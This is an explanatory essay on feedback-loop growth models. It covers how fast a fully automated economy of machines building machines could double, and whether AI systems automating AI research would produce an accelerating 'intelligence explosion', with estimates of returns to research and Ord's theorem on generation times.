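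Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, although at one point the note concludes that "a few years" is more likely. Binder's result is better evidence than the comparison of factory values, because his tables include the capital in mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on, which the comparison leaves out. His result isn't fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar credit him with helping to suggest their first method, but the agreement between the estimates makes a doubling time of a decade look unlikely for a fully automated economy.

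### How much could machines speed up their own growth?

The doubling time would keep falling as technology improved. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly from experience curves, which show how costs fall as producers make more of something. Across the whole economy, production has to double about three times before costs halve. In agriculture it takes between two and ten doublings, and in computer chips only 0.2. The only estimate for robots is one doubling, and it comes from an investment firm that doesn't provide its data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

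With three doublings, p is about 1.33 and each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years, so growth must hit a limit before then.

Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a limit on how fast machines could multiply. Some bacteria can double in hours, but they may be too simple to build a complex economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions. Davidson and Hadshar take this as proof that machines with some ability to sense and respond could multiply that fast, though they admit that fruit flies are weak and have limited mental abilities.

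The comparison with fruit flies is also weaker than it looks because flies feed on material that other organisms have already made, and they only make more flies. Self-replicating industry would have to mine and refine its own materials and produce every kind of machine in a modern economy. The flies show that physics allows fast replication, but not that factories can replicate nearly as fast.

Extending the experience curves gives an even wider range. By the time robots reached the limit set by the earth's energy supply, their doubling time would have fallen to a few days on a cautious assumption, a few hours on a middle one and less than a second on the most aggressive. Davidson and Hadshar say they haven't considered whether factories and infrastructure would improve as quickly as robots.

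### The time it takes to build

A factory under construction produces nothing. If every machine takes a certain time to build and install, the machines that start work today come from the smaller output of that earlier date. Growth is then slower:

growth rate = (growth rate without delay) × e^(−growth rate × delay)

The growth rate appears on both sides because a given delay reduces growth more when growth is faster. Binder finds that an automated US economy would grow by 79% a year at emergency production levels if there were no delays or higher mining costs. The table applies the formula to that rate, assuming the same delay for all goods. The last column shows the effect of technology so much better that growth without delay would be ten times as fast.

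| Delay | Doubling time with today's methods | Doubling time with much better technology |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 8 months |

Construction delays are hardly an obstacle to a doubling time of one or two years. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so the average delay between their arrival and the factory's completion is about half the building time.

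With a six-month delay, an economy could double every two weeks only if its machines were nearly 200,000 times as productive as today's. To double that fast, builders would have to not only make robots cheaper but also cut the time from raw material to working machine to weeks. This generation time therefore limits the loop much more as technology improves, and experience curves for cost provide little information about generation time.

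### Energy, ores and chips

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to be the final limit. If robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching the earth and each needed only as much power as a human body, about 100 watts, the planet could support 100 trillion of them. Binder's robots use about a kilowatt each, which would reduce the number to 10 trillion.

Growth would reach such limits quickly. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could increase by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which allows 10 to 13 doublings of output if energy use rises in step with it. At one doubling a year, the new growth mode would last little more than a decade. Measured in doublings, its length would still be ordinary, since output doubled about nine times during the farming era.

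Ores are a smaller problem in Binder's estimates. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so higher costs there have little effect on the total. Copper is the metal he worries about most. The average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and in an economy ten times as large, miners would have to use ore with about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms are bound inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is abundant but makes motors and transformers about 1.3 times as large.

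Oil would run short much sooner, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of what is left. Burning coal instead would badly damage the climate, so Binder also models an economy powered by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, which doubles in closer to two years than one. When a reader objected that four hours of battery storage would not be enough for a reliable supply, Binder agreed and referred to more detailed work later in the series.

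Another reader suggested that advanced computer chips might be the real obstacle, because the few highly specialised factories that make them take a long time to expand. Binder doubts this, because chips are a small part of the capital that an automated economy needs. But he acknowledges that a chip shortage could be hidden inside one of the larger industries in his tables, and that he hasn't studied the question in detail. In von Neumann's theory, a good can hold back the whole economy even if it is a tiny part of total output, so the small share of spending on chips doesn't rule them out as the obstacle.

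Davidson and Hadshar answer objections about scarce resources by arguing that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. But that record comes from an economy that doubled every few decades, and substitution might be harder if demand doubled every year. There would also be many more machines to work on finding substitutes, however.

### Would anyone want the output?

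One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a new car every other day. If machines ultimately produce things for people, growth should slow once people have enough.

Binder replies that this point is some way off. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that reinvested half of its output would still double every 20 months, and so would the goods available to people. Todd answers the related worry that unemployed workers couldn't afford to buy anything by pointing to the savings many Americans hold and the taxes that governments redistribute. He also expects wages to rise at first for jobs that machines can't yet do.

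Tenfold growth is only a little more than three doublings, however. After that, the case for further growth depends on new kinds of demand or on competition. Countries might keep reinvesting so that their rivals don't overtake them. Binder gives the example of two equal economies that could each grow by 80% a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first is about twice as large after two years. This makes continued growth plausible, but governments and owners would have to choose it.

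### Robots in production today

Actual robot production is still small, except for simple machines. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated worldwide robot production in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
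| Robotic arm | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The number of humanoid robots already doubles faster than Binder's automated economy, but we can learn little about self-replication from this. The number started near zero, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work. Human workers and existing industries also supply nearly everything that goes into them. Steam power in Britain grew steadily for similar reasons long before it could have driven its own growth.

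Companies plan to make far more humanoid robots than they do now. The American firm Agility says its factory will make 10,000 humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it currently makes between 150 and 500. Tesla hopes to sell its Optimus robot for less than $20,000. Binder's figure of $30,000 is also an estimate of what mass production could achieve.

Denain and Rivière also estimated how many humanoids could be built if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. They assume that humans still run the factories. A new factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world currently makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Allowing for new factories and more reducers,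 they consider yearly output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

They note that robotic arms already help to make other robots, but they don't say how much of the work the arms do, and they leave this feedback out of their projections. Their staffing estimates suggest that replacing the workers in robot factories would barely speed up production, because factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need only about 40,000 to 120,000 workers, or one for every 80 to 250 robots made each year. To multiply quickly, robots would also have to take over the much larger job of making components, mining ore and building factories and power stations.

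## What loop forms when AI systems design AI systems?

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described a feedback loop in the design of machines rather than their construction. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better machines. In a passage that Ord quotes, Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

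An intelligence explosion is not certain. A better machine is a better designer, but it also faces harder problems, because earlier designers have already found the easier improvements. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even fully automated AI research need not lead to an explosion, because ideas might get harder to find too quickly or the loop might run short of some other input.

### More researchers, harder problems

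Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the missing step with a simple example. In the example, a fixed set of computer chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The table shows two ways this could continue.

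| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, if problems get much harder | Months taken | Papers needed, if problems get slightly harder | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling requires exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes the same time, because the number of researchers also doubles. If it requires three times as many, the team can't keep up and progress slows. If it requires only one and a half times as many, progress speeds up, and in the model infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

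Ideas get harder to find in both columns, so that alone doesn't refute Good's argument. The outcome depends on how much harder they get to find each time the number of researchers doubles.

### Jones's equation with AI researchers

Economists usually describe research with an equation from Charles Jones, which Kremer also used in his model of farming populations:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant reflecting their productivity. As in Kremer's version, λ measures the return to having more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Usually λ is below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and need time to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. If β is 1 and the number of researchers is fixed, the growth rate of technology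 halves each time its level doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent p in the basic growth equation is 1−β, so growth slows whenever β is above 0. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is the number of times technology eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. If λ/β is 0.5 and the number of researchers doubles every 20 years, technology doubles every 40 years.

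Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. A becomes the efficiency of AI software, and the amount of research labour depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run:

L = C × A

Here C is the computing power devoted to research. Chips that run 1,000 AI researchers today will run 2,000 once the software is twice as efficient. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

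so p is now 1+λ−β. If C stays fixed, growth accelerates exactly when λ is greater than β, which means when λ/β is greater than 1.

The loop now produces its own researchers, which adds λ to the exponent. The corresponding link in Kremer's model added more, because 1% better farming technique supported about 3% more people, while 1% better software runs only 1% more AI researchers. Growth under farming could therefore accelerate with λ/β as low as one third. This comparison is limited because AI software has doubled in efficiency far more often than farming technique has, and β depends on what counts as a doubling.

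Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different quantities. In Ord's paper, r is the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, while in Forethought's work it is λ/β. The difference is easy to miss because both equal 1 at the point where growth starts to accelerate, but they can be far apart elsewhere. For example, when λ is 1 and β is 2, λ/β is 0.5 but the exponent is 0, so technology grows by the same absolute amount each year.

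### What a small difference does

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ−β is 0.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take only about 15 times as long as the first. If λ−β is −0.1, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, and the total time grows without limit.

The table assumes the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and 40 make it about a trillion times as efficient.

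| λ−β | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 3.7 years | 7 years |
| 0 | 100% | 5 years | 20 years |
| −0.1 | 107% | 7 years | 104 years |

Which side of the threshold the loop is on makes little difference over the first few doublings. The three cases would be hard to tell apart in the first couple of years, but they diverge enormously if the process can continue for many more doublings.

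The ratio λ/β determines whether growth accelerates, while the difference λ−β determines how quickly. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 2 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. With λ at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the ratio is also 2, but each doubling takes 93% as long. An estimate of λ/β alone is therefore not enough to predict how quickly growth will accelerate. Forethought's projections assume that λ is 1. If λ can't exceed 1, this assumption produces the sharpest acceleration or slowdown possible for a given ratio.

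Handing research over to AI would also cause a one-time jump in the speed of progress, whatever the value of λ/β. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power used to train a leading AI system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number would rise to millions within a few years. With that many AI researchers, software efficiency might double every month or two instead of every six months. If λ/β were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress would slow with each doubling, but software would still become about 30 times as efficient in ten months.

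### How large is λ/β?

Before AI takes over any research, researchers can estimate λ/β by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown.

In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues compared productivity growth with research effort and found evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research to keep growing at the same rate. For the American economy as a whole, productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a λ/β of 0.27. Bloom and his colleagues estimated about 0.32, assuming that λ is 1. If AI software behaved like this, each doubling of its efficiency at fixed computing power would take more than four times as long as the last.

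In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed the same data with a model that allows for random variation in progress. They got a similar value, about 0.25, but found that the data provide little evidence on whether research effort affects productivity at all. Effort and productivity rose together so closely that, for separating λ from β, 67 years of data are only about as informative as three independent observations. A standard test couldn't rule out that λ is 0.

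It would be surprising if research had no effect. More likely, the measure of research effort is poor. Bloom and his colleagues divided spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, and this may not track the research that made the economy more productive. The estimate of 0.3 is therefore reasonable only to someone who already believes that the measure tracks that research.

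Estimates of λ/β are higher for software. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues converted its gains in playing strength since 2013 into the increase in computing speed that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests per day. The best fit had λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so λ/β was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the threshold of 1, but not by enough to rule that value out.

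The chess result also shows that dividing one growth rate by the other can give a misleading estimate of λ/β. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing these gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This method works only if both growth rates have been steady for long enough to settle into a stable relationship.

Erdil and colleagues had just one average rate of improvement for each of four other kinds of software. They measured research effort by counting the people publishing papers in each field, started with a very wide range of possible values, and used the growth rates to narrow that range.

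| Field | What improved | Time for efficiency to double | λ/β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | Finding the best plan within fixed limits | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | Training programs to recognise images | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Learning by trial and error from less data | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | Checking whether logical conditions can all hold | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

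All four central values are above 1, but three of the ranges extend below it. The highest value has the weakest basis. Its doubling time combines the usual two-year doubling for computer hardware with a statement by other researchers that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. Three of the four central values are also within about 15% of the result of simple division, the method that failed for chess.

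The choice of whom to count as a researcher matters just as much. The computer-vision estimate implies that the number of researchers doubled about every 13 months while efficiency doubled every 9. If progress came from a smaller group that doubled every 8 months, dividing the researchers' doubling time by that of efficiency would give 0.9 instead of 1.4. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a young field, narrow measures of effort often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base.

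Forethought used these results to estimate λ/β for AI. It gave most weight to computer vision, and also mentioned an unpublished Epoch AI analysis that suggested a value at least as high for language models, the systems behind chatbots. It then adjusted the estimate by judgement. Improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, multiply the gains from better training and might double λ/β. New abilities, which efficiency measures miss, might double it again. Forethought guessed that λ/β is between 1 and 4.

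Those figures come from a period when researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, so Forethought lowered its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop with fixed computing power. If λ is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last at the bottom of that range and 71% as long at the top. The range therefore includes both a rapid slowdown and an explosion. Its main weakness is that nobody has measured the adjustments, which are as large as the estimates they start from.

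*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the wide disagreement among experts to flawed data and models in all the work so far. The evidence still suggests that returns to research are much higher in software than in the economy as a whole, high enough that acceleration is possible but cannot safely be assumed. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration for 2026, which uses different data, puts the current loop below the threshold for acceleration.

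### Better software, better chips and more chips

So far we have treated computing power, C, as fixed, but AI systems could increase it too. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three routes by which AI could improve AI. It could write better software, design better chips, or run the mines, factories and construction sites that produce more chips.

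They measure progress along all three routes in effective compute, which is the computing power needed to match an improvement without changing the software. Doubling the number of chips doubles effective compute, and so does doubling the software's efficiency. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rougher companion note, gives the values of λ/β.

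| Route | Main delay in each cycle | λ/β | Chance that this route accelerates alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Training a new AI system: about 3 months | about 1.2 | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Better chip designs | Adapting factories and making enough new chips: many months | about 4 | 65% | a millionfold |
| More chips | Building chip factories: years | above 1 | 80% | 100,000-fold |

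The software loop, in which AI systems improve AI software, is the fastest route but also the least certain to accelerate. Software improvements need no new buildings, and some don't require training a new system. AI companies can automate their own research more easily than anyone else's because they have direct access to the work and can produce the data needed to train AI to do it. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect this loop to start first.

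Chip design is harder to automate. Much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another, and checking an idea may require a physical experiment. But the returns have been much higher. Each doubling of all the inputs to chip research has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Research labour is only part of those inputs, so Davidson and colleagues reduce the figure to 3. They double it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable AI systems, then lower it to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. Some experts think current chip technology is close to fundamental limits, which would reduce the figure further.

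When the loop runs through making more chips, it is a case of machines making machines. It therefore accelerates only if better robots or production methods more than offset any growing scarcity of raw materials, which Davidson and colleagues consider likely.

The routes can also reinforce one another. Suppose λ/β is 0.6 for both software and chip design. When AI labour doubles, software eventually gains 0.6 of a doubling and chips gain another 0.6. Both gains increase the number of AI researchers that can work, so one doubling of labour leads to 1.2 more. Growth therefore accelerates, which neither route could achieve alone.

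For this reason, Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip design combined, and at 90% for all three routes. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The routes could also fail together, since all three loops would be weaker if greater intelligence turned out to be of little use in research. A combination that depends on new chips can't accelerate much faster than factories can make them.

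The ceilings are even more speculative than the odds. For software, Davidson and colleagues assume that training the first AI system to match top human experts will take about 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses while learning. Closing that gap accounts for five of the twelve factors of ten. The other seven come from a guess about how far software could improve beyond the brain. Without those seven, software could double in efficiency only about 17 times instead of 40. The ceiling for chip designs comes from a physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing, and the ceiling for chip numbers comes from the energy available on Earth. Capturing all of the sun's energy in space would raise the ceiling for chip numbers about a billionfold.

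Effective compute is already growing quickly while people still direct the work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of 1.5 a year and investment in computing hardware by 2.5, while algorithms have become three times as efficient each year. Together these amount to roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute a year. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would take about 25 years to become a trillion times as efficient. An accelerating loop would get there much sooner, but Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

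### More labour or more intelligence?

In the equation for AI research, doubling A means that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, each exactly as capable as before. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion. Good, by contrast, wrote about machines that grow more intelligent.

More researchers can't always make up for a lack of ability. A thousand copies of a mediocre mathematician might never find a proof that one excellent mathematician would find in a week. The exponent λ accounts for some of this by making extra researchers less useful, but estimates of λ come from human teams, whose members have different training and ideas. Identical copies of one AI system might duplicate each other's work more often than people do, or they might coordinate better.

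Economists keep the simpler version because efficiency is much easier to measure than intelligence. Forethought tries to cover both by counting a new ability as one doubling of software if it raises research output as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. This extends the equation to intelligence, but only by definition. Someone still has to measure how many doublings a given improvement in ability is worth, and the extra factor of two in Forethought's estimate is a guess at that number.

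Efficiency in training a system is likewise different from efficiency in running it. The computer-vision figures measure the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard, while the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the computing power needed to run each one. More efficient training still helps, because developers can use the computing power it saves to produce a larger and more capable system, but it doesn't directly increase the number of copies they can run.

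Cunningham and colleagues instead treat capability as a separate link in the loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find more improvements to algorithms. The loop could weaken at either link. If capability were near a ceiling, algorithms could keep getting more efficient while AI systems hardly improved as researchers.

Ord regards the labour version as a lower limit on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would when that was more effective. If the assumptions about labour hold, this option can only speed up the loop. How much faster it would make the loop is unknown because, as Ord notes, there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

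## Would the AI research loop run away, speed up or fade?

In the equation for automated AI research, progress fades if λ/β is below 1 and accelerates to infinity if it is above 1. This acceleration to infinity depends on the assumption that every improvement starts helping with research immediately. In practice, AI systems need time to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. In August 2026, Ord showed that this delay rules out infinite growth unless it shrinks towards zero.

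### Generation time and doubling time

Suppose A grows according to dA/dt = A², starting from 1, with time in years. This is hyperbolic growth, and A reaches infinity after one year. Now suppose the gain arrives only once a year and equals the square of A at the start of that year. A then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. Growth is still extremely fast, but A is finite at every date.

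The rule for growth is the same in both cases. In the first, each tiny gain immediately adds to the next one, as in a bank account with continuously compounded interest. In the second, gains have to wait for the next trip around the loop. The length of that wait is the generation time, which is related to the doubling time like this:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(growth factor per trip)

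A loop that quadruples capability every six months has a doubling time of three months, the same as a loop that doubles it every three months. The doubling time can also fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Suppose each trip round the loop takes six months, and successive trips multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time then falls from six months to about three weeks. If capability starts at 2 and the pattern continues, after five years it is a number with 309 digits, which is still finite because the loop has completed only ten trips.

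### Ord's theorem

Let Tₙ be the time taken by the nth trip around the loop, and ΔAₙ the amount that trip adds to capability. Ord proved that capability becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If the trip times don't add up to a finite total, only finitely many trips fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the total gain is limited, capability stays below some ceiling however many trips there are. If the times do add up to a finite total and the total gain has no limit, infinitely many trips finish by a finite date and take capability past every level.

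A fixed minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in a finite time. If each trip around the loop takes at least three months, at most 40 trips fit into ten years, and 40 finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each one is.

Trips that keep getting shorter may not be enough either. Suppose the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. A thousand trips take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4, but the total grows without limit as trips are added. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, all the trips together take about 101 years. Capability then becomes infinite within that time, even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to it.

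In that last example, though, the first million trips together add only about 14 to capability. The theorem separates infinite growth from finite growth, but it doesn't determine how fast capability grows.

### Solomonoff's example with a three-month floor

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years while humans did the research, but would take only two years to halve once AI systems could do as much research as all human computer scientists. His equations reached infinity in less than five years if each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to all those scientists, and in more than 21 years with a hundredth of that budget. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought research capacity would very likely grow a hundredfold before then.

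Ord's simpler version leaves out the budget. In it, computer speed doubles after two years, again after one more year, again after another half a year, and so on, becoming infinite after four years.

Now suppose that each new generation of computers takes at least three months to produce. The outcome depends on what the AI researchers do once they can double computer speed in less than three months. They might still achieve only one doubling per generation, or use the whole three months to achieve more. The table shows computer speed as a multiple of its starting value.

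| Years from the start | No floor | Floor, one doubling per trip | Floor, gains per trip keep rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 64 |
| 4.25 | – | 64 | 16,384 |
| 4.5 | – | 128 | a number with 621 digits |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | larger still |

If computer speed doubles once per trip, growth becomes exponential. Computers get 16 times as fast each year, and each doubling takes an eighth as long as it did at the start. If gains per trip keep rising, the floor stops speed from becoming infinite but hardly delays the explosion. The researchers would complete two doublings in one trip, eight in the next and 2,048 in the one after that, which is more than any real technology could achieve.

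Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied a case between these two by adding a fixed delay to an equation like the one for AI research. They also found that any delay, however short, prevents infinite growth, but that growth still keeps speeding up when λ/β is above 1. The number of doublings completed eventually rises by a factor of roughly λ/β during each period of delay. With a three-month delay and λ/β at 1.386, a value they use only for illustration, that number would grow almost fourfold each year. A minimum generation time therefore cannot bring growth back to a steady rate unless the gain per trip also stops rising.

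### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the basic growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity. This is a consequence of using a power of A. A different equation gives growth that keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite, even without any delay:

dA/dt = A log A

Here the growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount each time A doubles. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, at equal intervals. The table compares the length of each doubling, in years, under this equation and under hyperbolic growth at p = 1.5. It assumes that the first doubling takes 100 years and that A starts at 2 in the new equation.

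| Doubling | Hyperbolic, p = 1.5 | A log A |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 71 | 58 |
| 3rd | 50 | 42 |
| 5th | 25 | 26 |
| 10th | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| 20th | 0.14 | 7.0 |

The two are hard to tell apart for the first five doublings, but the twentieth doubling takes about 50 days in one and seven years in the other.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier modelled a loop in which computers produce knowledge and knowledge improves computers. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), knowledge grows exponentially if total computing power is proportional to it. If knowledge increases both the power of each computer and the number of computers, total power rises with the square of knowledge, and knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) shows that if knowledge, A, grows at the rate A(1 + log A),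 it stays finite at all times, but at the rate A(1 + log A)² it again becomes infinite in a finite time.

Ord suggests that A log A could arise in AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn from one another. He considers this a narrow possibility in a smooth equation, since even a small increase in the difficulty of finding ideas could slow growth to exponential or less. When each trip around the loop takes time, however, growth normally speeds up without becoming infinite. This happens whenever the yearly gain rises faster than A itself but the generation time can't shrink to zero.

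Rising growth rates are therefore not enough to show that a loop is running away. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times its starting value after a year, but it would never reach infinity.

### How long does each trip take?

AI research contains many loops, and Ord puts their generation times anywhere from seconds to decades. The table compares them with the loops behind farming and industry, which Ord doesn't do. It combines several researchers' figures with rough estimates for fine-tuning and human generations. A scaffold is the software around an AI model that gives it tools and instructions, and fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.

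| Process | Approximate time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a scaffold | seconds or more | Ord |
| Fine-tuning a model | hours to weeks | rough estimate |
| Training a new leading model | 3 months or more | Chan and colleagues |
| Producing a new chip design in quantity | many months | Davidson and colleagues |
| Building a chip factory | years | Davidson and colleagues |
| Replacing the most advanced method of printing chips | decades | Ord |
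| Factories producing as much capital as they use | 2 years | Davidson and Hadshar |
| A human generation | 25–30 years | rough estimate |

The figure for factories is strictly a doubling time, though building a factory takes about as long.

Between 100 and 120 three-month training runs fit into one human generation. If each training run and each human generation brought the same percentage gain, AI software would improve more than 100 times as fast as anything that depended on raising another generation of people. The speedup from farming to industry was smaller, with the average doubling time of world output falling about 43-fold in Roodman's series.

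But the gain per trip around the loop matters just as much. World output took about 1,300 years to double under farming, which is roughly 50 human generations, so it grew about 1.5% per generation. An AI loop that gained 1.5% every three months would take about 12 years to double, which isn't much faster than world output has grown recently. The AI loop would need a much larger gain per trip, as well as a short generation time, to produce another change as large as industrialisation.

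The fastest loops probably can't keep producing large gains. An AI system could rewrite its own scaffold, the software around its model, thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Larger gains may require training a new model, so training time could limit how fast the loop runs.

Chan and colleagues estimate that full automation could make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if returns to research stayed high and nothing else held it back. To sustain that pace with three-month training runs, each new model would have to deliver about two and a half years' worth of progress at today's rate, unless developers shortened the runs or improved existing models instead. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would limit progress.

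### Could training runs keep getting shorter?

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues that retraining would slow the loop but not stop it from accelerating. When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time, so some of the gains can go towards shorter runs.

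In the note's central case, if retraining is ignored, AI software has to double in efficiency about five times before research goes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, developers also have to halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. If research sped up so sharply that one doubling was enough, retraining would raise the number from one to two, a much larger proportional increase.

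The delay is also longer if automation arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. The note models this case by assuming that software initially improves about ten times as fast as it did in 2025. The table shows how many months software takes to reach infinity in each version of the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
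|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

These results are consistent with Ord's theorem, because in the model training can keep speeding up without limit. Forethought accepts that AI systems would reach some other limit first. Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum, so they disagree about how short training could become. Cutting a 100-day training run to one day would use nearly seven doublings of efficiency, if enough of the training can happen in parallel.

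### How far could AI improve with a minimum generation time?

The gains could still be enormous if each trip around the research loop took at least three months. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* assumes that after AI research is automated, software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits, or roughly 20 to 53 doublings. At one doubling every three months, this would take between 5 and 13 years. At a tenfold gain every three months, it would take between a year and a half and four years. These limits are guesses, but the three-month minimum would only delay reaching them.

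Ord describes one plausible path in four phases. Human researchers first improve AI at a steady rate. Automation then shortens each trip around the loop, so the growth rate rises. Once trips can't get any shorter, growth steadies at a much higher rate, as long as each trip brings the same percentage gain. Finally, AI approaches some limit and growth slows. The first three phases look like a transition between growth modes, though in AI capability rather than world output.

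Even a constant speed-up could matter a great deal. If automated research always ran ten times as fast as human research, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Can anyone tell which path the loop is on?

No measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth ends in infinity, because that depends on how the loop behaves at every later stage. Ord therefore counts a measured loop strength above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion. He proposes that AI companies also report their generation times.

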